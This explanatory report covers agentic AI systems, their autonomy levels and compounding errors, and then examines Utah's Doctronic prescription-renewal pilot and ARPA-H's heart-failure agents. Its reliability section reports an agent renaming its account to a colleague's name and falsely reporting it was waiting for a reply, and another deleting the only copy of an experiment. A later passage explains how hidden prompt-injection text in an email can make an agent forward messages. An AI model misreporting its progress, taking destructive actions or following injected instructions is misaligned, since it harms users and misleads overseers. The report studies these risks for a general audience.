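# Agentic AI in health, energy, finance and defence: what autonomous systems now do, and how they are tested and overseen

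## What an AI agent is and how it differs from an assistant

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), the type of program behind ChatGPT, which is trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. An assistant that runs on the same model answers questions and drafts documents, such as emails, on request, but the user decides what to do with them. An agent can also send the email, read the reply and put the agreed date in a calendar. "Agentic AI" refers to agents and to systems made of several of them. Health services, grid operators, banks and armed forces have begun to use or test them in work where a mistaken action can cause financial loss or deaths.

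Agents are older than language models. In *Agentic AI*, an introduction from the French data protection authority CNIL, Darous (2026) counts robot vacuum cleaners and computer-controlled video game characters among the early ones. The newer kind appeared as developers connected language models to other software. ChatGPT could only produce text when OpenAI released it in November 2022. It could browse the web from March 2023, and from June 2025 it supported the Model Context Protocol, a standard from the AI company Anthropic that lets a model operate many outside applications.

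### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. Suppose a man asks one to move Thursday's dental appointment to next week without disturbing his meetings.

1. The software around the model gives it the goal, along with standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The model writes a plan: look up the appointment, read next week's calendar, find the clinic's free times, book one, cancel Thursday.
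3. The model makes a tool call, which is a request to outside software. Since a language model produces only text, the call is a short structured message that names the calendar program and the dates. The surrounding software checks that the agent may use the calendar, then runs the request.
4. The calendar returns a list of meetings, and the surrounding software adds the list to what the model reads before its next step.
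5. The model revises the plan. The clinic turns out to have one free time next week, in the middle of a team meeting, so the model looks for times with another dentist at the same practice.
6. The agent stops or escalates. If the other dentist has a suitable time, the agent books it, cancels Thursday and reports back. If not, it hands the decision to the man and asks whether the meeting can move. Escalation means exactly this: the agent passes a case to a person because a rule or its own uncertainty calls for it.

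In a longer task the middle of the loop may repeat hundreds of times.

The model chooses each step, but its tools, memory and permissions determine what those choices can lead to. Tools are outside programs the agent can use, such as a calendar, a patient database or a payment service. Memory holds information between steps and sometimes between sessions, such as the name of the user's usual dentist. Permissions set which tools the agent may use, on whose account and up to what limit. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the software that connects all this to the model the harness. A spending limit in the harness still holds when the model makes a mistake, which a written instruction not to overspend can't guarantee.

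Larger systems also have an orchestrator, which divides the job among agents and coordinates them. To make the charts in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick gave an orchestrator agent a few sentences of suggestions, and it started other agents, instructed them and relayed their results. The research, graphs and layout took minutes instead of the hours he would have needed. He writes that with the chatbots of early 2024, he would have had to guide the AI through every new step.

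### Assistants, workflows and older machines

An assistant and an agent may share the same model, so the difference lies in the system built around the model. If the man asked an assistant about the dental appointment, it might suggest a message to the clinic, but he would still have to make the booking himself. The distinction is blurred because many assistants also make tool calls to search the web. Darous cites a useful test from Inria, the French computing research institute, which is that agentic AI acts autonomously and does not just access information. Cancelling an appointment meets this test because it changes something outside the system, whereas searching a calendar only retrieves information.

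Fixed workflow automation also takes actions, but a programmer sets the steps in advance. When a patient fills in a form, for example, the program always copies the date into a calendar and then sends a confirmation. In an agent, the model chooses the next step, so a workflow that uses a language model to sort incoming messages is not an agent if the programmer still determines what follows each result.

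Trading algorithms and industrial controllers may have more freedom to act without human approval than most AI agents. A trading program can sell shares in a fraction of a second, and a controller in a power station adjusts valves all day according to pressure readings. Many of these systems resemble what *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) calls reactive agents, which follow rules of the form "if this condition, then that action". A purely reactive agent can handle only situations that its designers considered in advance, but this lets engineers list the conditions and test the response to each. An LLM agent accepts a goal in ordinary language and can attempt cases that nobody foresaw, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

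### Unsettled definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, distinguishes AI agents from agentic AI in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. It defines an AI agent as a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them partly by itself, using tools where they help, to reach a set goal. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that break down tasks, collaborate and pursue complex objectives over long periods with little supervision. By these definitions, the dental scheduler is an AI agent and Mollick's team of chart-makers is agentic AI.

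Other writers make the distinction differently. Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, reserve "agentic AI" for systems that plan and decide independently, however many agents they contain, and contrast them with traditional agents that follow set instructions. AI companies' definitions also differ. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's depends on whether the model directs its own process and use of tools. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven regulatory and industry texts and found technical inaccuracies in every definition.

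The broad sense of agentic AI, which covers both single agents and teams, is the practical one for comparing uses across industries, because a single agent with access to a payment system can do as much harm as a group. A product's label is less informative than which actions the system can take and when a person has to step in.

### A scale of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It sets out a scale of five levels, each named after the role left to the user. To show how the levels differ, the paper gives one agent, with the same tools, the same request at each level, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

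| Level | User's role | Division of work | The research request at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The user finds and reads reports; the agent suggests search terms and writes summaries |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act; the user can take over at any time | The user edits the agent's plan, hands it the reading and keeps the data analysis |
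| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | The agent asks which literature to explore further and revises its work after comments |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone except at obstacles and consequential actions | The agent picks sources and data, asks for logins and seeks a yes or no on the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user can read logs and press an emergency off-switch | The agent delivers a finished report |

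*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea machines, and to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from ability. A very capable agent can be at level 1 if it must consult its user before each action, while a program that can only do arithmetic can be at level 5 if it runs all day without supervision. They use "agency" for the capacity to carry out actions, which grows with the tools available to the agent. An agent that has many tools but must often ask for approval has high agency and low autonomy.

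The scale needs adjusting for use inside institutions. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, but a patient may request a prescription from a system that a doctor supervises. The doctor's role is then a better guide to the level of control than the patient's. The level can also vary by action within a single system. The dental agent, for example, might read calendars at level 5 and cancel appointments at level 4.

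Engineers, regulators and armed forces often use two simpler terms. A human is "in the loop" if they must approve an action before it takes effect, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. At level 4 the user is in the loop for actions that need approval, and at most on the loop for the rest. Level 5 leaves only on-the-loop control, which works only if someone is watching and has time to react, so it is of little use for a payment that clears in a second.

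Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can weaken approval as a safeguard. A supervisor who has approved fifty sound requests in a row may only glance at the next one. Feng and colleagues warn that at level 4, disengaged users may rubber-stamp actions they never meant to allow. They also point out that the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and it may get that wrong.

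### Why many steps change the risk

An assistant's mistake usually has no further effect until a person acts on it, whereas an agent may base its next step on the mistake. In the simplest model, where a task needs *N* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and nothing corrects errors, the chance of a faultless run is *p*^*N*. At 99% per step, that is about 61% over 50 steps and 37% over 100. According to Wang and colleagues, the chance falls below half at 69 steps. For 90% of 100-step runs to be faultless, each step would need a success rate of about 99.9%.

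Checking and retrying raise the chance that each step succeeds. If a check after every step detects a share *c* of the errors, and the agent retries a step once when an error is detected, with the same chance of success *p*, then each step succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*. The second term is the chance that the step fails, the check detects the failure and the retry works.

| Share of errors detected | Success per step | Over 50 steps | Over 100 steps |
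|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 61% | 37% |
| Half | 99.5% | 78% | 60% |
| Nine in ten | 99.9% | 95% | 90% |

All of the gain between the top row and the bottom row comes from detecting errors, since the model itself is no better. The calculation is optimistic, however, because it assumes that the check never rejects good work, that errors are independent and that a failed attempt does no damage before the retry.

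Errors in real runs are far from independent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. A step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Once an agent had made a mistake, it completed the task only 30.5% of the time. Part of this pattern may arise because hard tasks produce many errors regardless of what came before. But Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which inserting false earlier outputs into an agent's history lowered its later accuracy, so earlier errors do seem to cause later ones. The simple formula does not always overestimate success, though, because when the same number of errors is concentrated in a few runs, more of the other runs have none. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long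 tasks, reports success rates both above and below those the formula predicts.

The quality of the check depends on the evidence available. In Rahman and colleagues' data, software-engineering agents often missed their mistakes yet recovered, because the environment gave them rich feedback. Agents operating a computer terminal more often detected the error but stayed stuck. Rereading the agent's own account provides little evidence, since the account may contain the original mistake.

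Wang and colleagues retell a run in which an agent's small error went uncorrected. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", then sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Nothing in the run prompted a check that the message had reached the right person, and the account kept its new name. Narrower permissions would have prevented the renaming, but not the misdirected message.

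### Actions that cannot be undone

A retry helps only if the first attempt left things as they were. The dental agent can reverse a mistaken calendar entry by deleting it. But once it has cancelled Thursday's appointment and another patient has taken the slot, the man may not get it back. A sensible agent would therefore book the new time before cancelling the old one. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that approving an action beforehand does not make it easier to undo, which discussions of human approval tend to miss. Whether someone can undo an action depends on the action itself and on how hard it is to reverse in practice.

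Wang and colleagues use a small model to illustrate how recovery and lasting damage interact. In each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing beyond repair. Without any recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step also gives a 25% chance of removing the error, about 60% survive. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that detecting errors quickly matters, because they have to be corrected before the damage becomes permanent.

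Retrying can also cause damage. If the clinic's computer accepts a booking but the confirmation is lost, the agent can try again and book twice. A duplicate payment or prescription is more serious. In one 2026 benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. The usual remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. In another benchmark, this cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents complicate this remedy because the model writes the request afresh each time, so a key computed from the original wording may no longer match.

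Success at the task can hide such damage. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest folder it could find. The benchmark scored the run as solved, even though the folder had held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

Other people can deliberately make an agent take harmful actions through prompt injection, which is text hidden in what the agent reads that makes it follow their instructions. It works because the model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page or email in the same stream of text, and has no reliable way to separate information from instructions. An email in the user's inbox might contain, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to forward recent messages to a stranger. An assistant that follows it may produce a strange summary, while an agent with permission to send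 email may forward the messages. The attack can also arrive through a compromised tool or stay in the agent's memory until a later session. Limiting what the agent can send, and to whom, reduces the harm even when the model follows the injected instruction.

### What agents can do in late 2026

The best-known measure of agents' abilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its "50% time horizon" is the time a person would need to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). An agent may finish the same tasks much faster. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the leading model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November the figure was about a working week and doubling every 3.6 months, according to reporting by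 The Information relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). A 50% failure rate may be tolerable when an agent drafts a program, but not when it writes a prescription.

Progress is slower on tasks whose answers can't be tested as right or wrong. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tried six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real work tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

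The OECD's *Putting agentic AI systems to work* draws on interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries, and none reported giving agentic AI unrestricted autonomy. The organisations mostly used it for structured tasks whose results they could check and whose errors were limited or reversible. Many let agents run alone up to a fixed checkpoint, where a person had to review the work before it went further.

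## Health: AI that renews prescriptions in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines through an AI agent from the company Doctronic. State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Utah agreed to waive some of its rules temporarily and study the results. A doctor had to approve every renewal for at least the first seven months, although Nolan (2026) reported at the launch that AI was now prescribing with "no doctor required".

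A prescription for a long-term drug allows a fixed number of refills. When they run out, the patient needs a new authorisation even if nothing has changed. Doctronic argued in its proposal to the state that this process takes up doctors' time and leaves some patients without their medicine, and that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that failure to take prescribed medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. Even if both figures are right, they don't show how many people faster renewals would help.

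### How a request moves through the system

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the steps. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. Suppose a woman in a rural county takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug on the agreement's list, and has no refills left.

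1. She creates an account. The site tells her that she is dealing with generative AI, how the company will use her data and how she can complain to the state. An outside service such as CLEAR or ID.me verifies her identity, which also prevents one person from collecting renewals under several accounts.
2. She uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Image-recognition software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to her identity. If this fails, the process ends and she gets an email address for technical support.
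3. The system makes a tool call to Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records, to look for a more recent prescription. If her doctor has changed the dose since the date on the label, the system escalates the case to a clinician with a Utah licence.
4. The agent asks what she takes the drug for, whether it works and whether she has side effects. It also asks about allergies, new illnesses, other medicines and supplements, and any blood tests that the drug calls for.
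5. The agent compares her answers with clinical guidelines. If a renewal is appropriate, it sends a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy, although in the first phase of the pilot a doctor has to approve it first. If the case is complex, contradictory or outside the guidelines, the agent escalates it to a doctor.

The woman can ask for a doctor at any point. Her pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. The software logs every decision, and a language model checks all the conversations for errors. But no step in the workflow informs the doctor who first prescribed the lisinopril of the renewal.

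Much of this resembles fixed workflow automation, because the company set the order of the main steps in advance. The AI has discretion mostly in the interview and in choosing whether to renew or escalate.

Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients the AI does not clear can have a free video visit with a doctor. It also reports that each renewal costs $4, which Doctronic says covers identity verification and retrieving medical records. Under the signed agreement, Doctronic was to pay for identity verification itself.

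### Limits on the AI and the rules Utah waived

The agreement lists 192 drugs, from melatonin and vitamin E to the blood thinner apixaban, though later accounts give 191 or "about 190". The list excludes controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers, and Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company had also removed all injectable drugs for safety. The AI can't start a new prescription or change a treatment, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

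These limits rule out some of the worst errors. For example, the agent can't mistakenly raise a dose tenfold, because it can't change doses. Its most dangerous mistake is renewing a drug that the patient should have stopped or changed, which is harder to notice because the prescription looks the same as the last one.

Utah could make the agreement because its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it a regulatory sandbox, a programme that suspends particular rules for a company testing a new technology. Companies in any industry can apply. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes the approach as learning as it goes, in which officials use the trials to work out what permanent rules the state might need.

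For Doctronic, the state waived or relaxed four sets of rules:

- The AI may authorise renewals, and the Division of Professional Licensing will not treat this as practising without a licence.
- The AI counts as meeting a telehealth provider's duties to take a history and refer patients onward if it follows the steps in the agreement.
- The AI does not have to create and keep a medical record for each patient, or make one available to them.
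- The division will not discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient.

Privacy, cybersecurity and federal law still apply in full, and patients keep the right to sue.

### Three phases of review

Under the agreement, human review shrinks as the pilot goes on. In phase one, a doctor reviews every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy. In phase three, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. This phase also includes a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

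Phase one is the only phase in which a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes through. In phase two, the patient may have been taking the drug for days before a doctor reads the case, so the review can limit harm but can't always prevent it. In phase three, at least nine out of ten renewals go without a doctor's review unless the AI refers the case to a doctor, or the pharmacist or patient asks for a review.

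Later descriptions of the phases differ. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (April 2026) restates them without giving numbers. Medical Economics and *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) both apply the threshold of 250 to each class of drugs instead of the whole pilot.

| Account | Phase one | Phase two | Phase three |
|---|---|---|---|
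| Signed agreement, October 2025 | First 250 patients, before issue | Next 1,000 patients, after issue | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Utah Division of Professional Licensing, April 2026 | Every renewal, before issue | Review soon after issue | Random samples |
| Fierce Healthcare, seven months in | Every renewal, before issue | 10% of cases | Random samples |
| Nonalgorithmic, November 2026 | First 250 requests in each group of drugs, before issue | Next 1,000, after issue | The AI works alone and escalates by its own rules |

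The difference between the second and third rows matters most, because a 10% sample in phase two would remove the stage in which doctors check every automated renewal. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the terms may have changed since October 2025. These accounts don't show which version now applies.

In July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase one seven months after its launch, and Nonalgorithmic's articles from November and December mention no change. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. If the threshold applies to each class separately, doctors would have to review 2,250 decisions before the whole list left phase one, which would help explain the slow progress. The state also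 requires consistent safety before phase two can begin.

The agreement ran for 12 months from 24 October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to a year. Nonalgorithmic still described the pilot as operating under such an agreement on 1 December 2026.

### What the results show

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations and asked for more information on the rest, which then went to a second doctor. At least one of the two doctors endorsed the renewal in 97% of cases. The figures for every 100 requests are roughly as follows.

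| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| AI did not recommend renewal | 28 |

The 97% is a generous measure because a second doctor looked at a recommendation only if the first had doubts. The second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but agreements were never rechecked, even if the first doctor had wrongly approved a renewal. Both doctors also relied on the information the AI had gathered. If the woman on lisinopril forgot to mention that her kidneys had worsened, the AI and the doctors would have missed it, and their agreement would have counted as a success.

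The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who may have had an interest in the outcome. They also had the AI's recommendation in front of them when they judged it, so automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, may have influenced them. Some disagreement is normal among doctors, however, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other.

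When the AI escalated a case on clinical grounds, the doctors thought it was right in 69% of cases and overly cautious in 31%. If all 28 requests the AI did not recommend were clinical escalations, it sent about nine patients in every 100 to a doctor unnecessarily. This is the safer kind of error, but it reduces the time the service saves. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. A looser threshold would probably also approve more renewals that doctors would reject, and the agreement rates from the stricter version would no longer apply to the system in use.

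The company's proposal also cites a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, whose authors include Pavelle and Oskowitz. Doctronic's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The study tested the treatment of new complaints, so it provides little evidence about whether an old prescription is still suitable.

Data from a longer period look less favourable. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained figures that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the radio station KUER published them on 22 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600, or at most 26%. Nonalgorithmic does not define "completed". It probably means that the agent took those requests all the way to a renewal, while the others ended earlier because a check failed, the drug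 was not on the list, the patient gave up or a doctor took over. It can't mean that the AI issued a prescription without a doctor if phase one was still in force.

This would also explain the gap between 26% and the 72% in the five-month results, which probably left out requests that never reached a clinical decision. The 26% figure is the better guide to how much work the system saves doctors, and the 72% figure to its decisions on the cases it can assess.

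Of the renewals doctors had reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both doctors disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the fewer than 600 completed requests, the rate is slightly above 2%, close to the five-month figure. The phase-one review should have stopped these renewals before they reached a pharmacy. At that rate, 1,000 phase-three renewals would include about 22 such cases, and a 5–10% sample would contain one or two of them.

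It is uncertain how serious the system's disagreements with doctors were. The company had rated them as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. However, a few hundred reviewed cases are too few to rule out a rare, serious harm. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave had found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

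The office started an independent review only after the launch. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises an earlier commentary in which the health-law professor Michelle Mello noted that the state had no plans for one. Mello later joined the state's healthcare AI advisory group. According to Nonalgorithmic, ten volunteer clinicians were examining the company's data in November, without an official auditor.

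### The dispute with the Medical Licensing Board

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on the licensing of doctors, learned about the pilot after it had gone live. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs, and that without this, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, later told the Associated Press that a drug prescribed in the past is not necessarily appropriate now.

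The state refused the next day. The Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that it already met the standard of care because a doctor checked every renewal. They also objected that the members had written their letter outside a public meeting. The argument about doctors' approval is sound for phase one, but it does not address the board's concern about automated renewals, because the later phases are meant to work without that approval.

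Others shared the board's worries. Perrone reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. One critic in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) wanted the state to suspend the pilot and redesign it to produce useful long-term information. The office has since formed a joint working group with the board.

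The most substantial disagreement is about health records. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but a clinic's electronic record also contains test results, blood-pressure readings, diagnoses and doctors' notes. If a blood test last month showed that the woman's kidneys were failing, the result would be in her clinic's record but not in Surescripts. Nonalgorithmic discusses an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found nothing in public documents to show that the system could read laboratory results or doctors' notes. They wrote that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not see.

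In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered three responses. Option A would allow an AI renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment. Option B would require the company to recommend one of these and record why any patient declined. Option C would change nothing. The office chose option B.

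The office argued that a strict rule would hold the AI to a higher standard than existing practice. Utah's pharmacists may already give an emergency supply of many drugs without a doctor's approval, telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions without earlier records, and clinics commonly approve renewals in batches with little individual review. The office admitted that national data on how carefully clinics review renewals are limited, and it gave no error rate for these renewals. It also conceded that past records matter most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

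Two other parts of the office's case are weak. It warned that option A would restrict access for people without a regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. But these people could still have used the service by accepting the free appointment. The office also wrote that the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. But the list includes metformin, even though the memorandum itself says kidney tests are relevant to that drug. It also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that, as Nonalgorithmic notes, requires blood tests for safe use.

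The office proposed tighter rules for the riskiest drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the drugs the AI could renew. For apixaban and two similar drugs, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent medicines and planned procedures before each refill, and escalate if any answer was yes. These patients would also need current laboratory results on file, a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a doctor's review twice a year after that. The office proposed further visits or tests for people on steroids and the diuretic chlorthalidone. According to the state's slides, the state removed one drug and improved the requirements on records.

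### Liability and federal law

When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can complain to the licensing board or sue the doctor for malpractice. The Utah agreement limits what a complaint can achieve, because the state will not discipline a doctor who is only the named prescriber. The agreement still allows malpractice suits, but Doctronic's terms of service made suing harder. The office's memorandum describes a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. At $4 per renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200.

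The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals, and its slides list updated terms among the changes to the pilot. Jaiswal and colleagues, writing in August, still found terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for its AI. Nobody knows how a court would divide responsibility among the company, its doctors and the pharmacy. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello says the courts haven't settled the question mostly because no one has brought it to them.

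A state can't waive federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that makes treatment decisions. The agreement leaves it to Doctronic to obtain any federal permission it needs. In an interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This lets the pilot continue, but it is not an FDA finding that the system is safe.

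### Later pilots and a draft law

Utah has since approved other medical pilots. One allows Legion Health to use AI to renew some psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, up to 500,000 people in the state lack adequate access to mental health care. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that on 5 October the state announced further trials in prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, this time with outside evaluators. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Nolla and August AI among the companies taking part and reports that the hospital groups Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on.

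The acne trial goes further than Doctronic's because the AI issues initial prescriptions. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) calls it the first state-regulated path of its kind, and doctors must review every case. Mello had warned about such gradual expansion, although she considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low-risk. The state's slides mention about 40 more proposals, which doctors and pharmacists in a new advisory network help review. Doctronic has also held talks with Arizona and Wyoming, and Pavelle points to the federal ADVOCATE programme for heart-disease agents as a sign of wider government interest.

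A draft state law of 24 November would replace some of these case-by-case arrangements with general rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft sorts medical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system follows an approved protocol and acts before a provider reviews the case. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The draft defines meaningful review as a provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient before the output reaches the patient.

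Under these definitions, Doctronic's AI would be assistive in phase one but not in phase two. Meaningful review excludes checking prescriptions afterwards, checking only a sample, and approval by a clinician who has too many cases or too little time to judge each one. A doctor who approved renewals without judging each one would therefore not satisfy the draft, even in phase one. Directive and autonomous systems could operate only inside the sandbox.

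The draft would also settle part of the liability question. No sandbox agreement could waive malpractice liability, and anyone who controls a system that acts before review could face a malpractice claim as a health care provider would. That includes the developer and anyone else with the practical ability to configure or disable the system, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. Nonalgorithmic points out that the wording does not exclude hospitals, which could matter to the two groups that have just joined the pilots.

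## Health: heart-failure agents watched by a second AI

The ADVOCATE programme is funding AI agents that could change the dose of a prescription, which Doctronic's prescription-renewal agent in Utah can't do. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds ambitious medical research, launched the programme in January 2026 and announced the participating teams in September. ARPA-H wants the FDA to authorise an AI agent that treats heart failure, a condition in which the heart can't pump enough blood for the body's needs. A second AI would monitor the agent so that doctors no longer have to approve each action. The programme has not yet produced any clinical results.

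### Why heart failure

Effective drugs exist for heart failure, but finding the right doses takes months. Hodson (2026), in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*, relays figures from one of the funded companies. About 7.7 million Americans have the condition. Doctors treat it with four classes of drug, which they introduce and increase gradually, checking blood pressure, kidney function and other laboratory results at each step. In major patient registries, only about 1% of eligible patients were taking target doses of at least three classes.

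ARPA-H blames this mainly on a shortage of cardiologists. Atman cites a 2024 analysis that found no cardiologists in 1,454 of the 3,143 US counties. But patients in a registry are usually already under a doctor's care, so the shortage can't be the whole explanation. Each dose change requires another contact with a clinician, and even a patient who lives near a cardiologist may see one only a few times a year.

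ARPA-H estimates that a successful programme would save $28 billion a year on heart-failure care alone, or about $3,600 a year for each of Atman's 7.7 million patients. The agency's announcement gives no calculation to support the estimate.

### What the agent may do

ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), which invited teams to apply, describes the agent's job. A doctor would prescribe the agent to a patient. It would read the patient's electronic health record and wearable-device data, and talk with the patient by voice or text. It could suggest diagnoses, move appointments and advise on diet and exercise. It could also change existing prescriptions for heart failure, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). Urgent cases would go to the clinical team.

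The health system that runs the agent decides which of these actions it may take, but must require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. On the five-level scale of autonomy, the agent would be at level 4 in those situations and close to level 5 in the rest. The programme's manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, compares the work to what a cardiologist could do over the phone, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. ARPA-H told applicants in its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that it preferred more automation. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, responded that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns.

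ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of a four-year, $62.7 million programme. The companies building the clinical agents must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of receiving their contracts, or by around September 2028.

### Where clinical authority sits

Three companies are building competing clinical agents, which differ mainly in which part of the system decides on treatment. Suppose a man with heart failure takes spironolactone, which can raise the potassium in his blood to a dangerous level. His agent has to decide whether to increase the dose.

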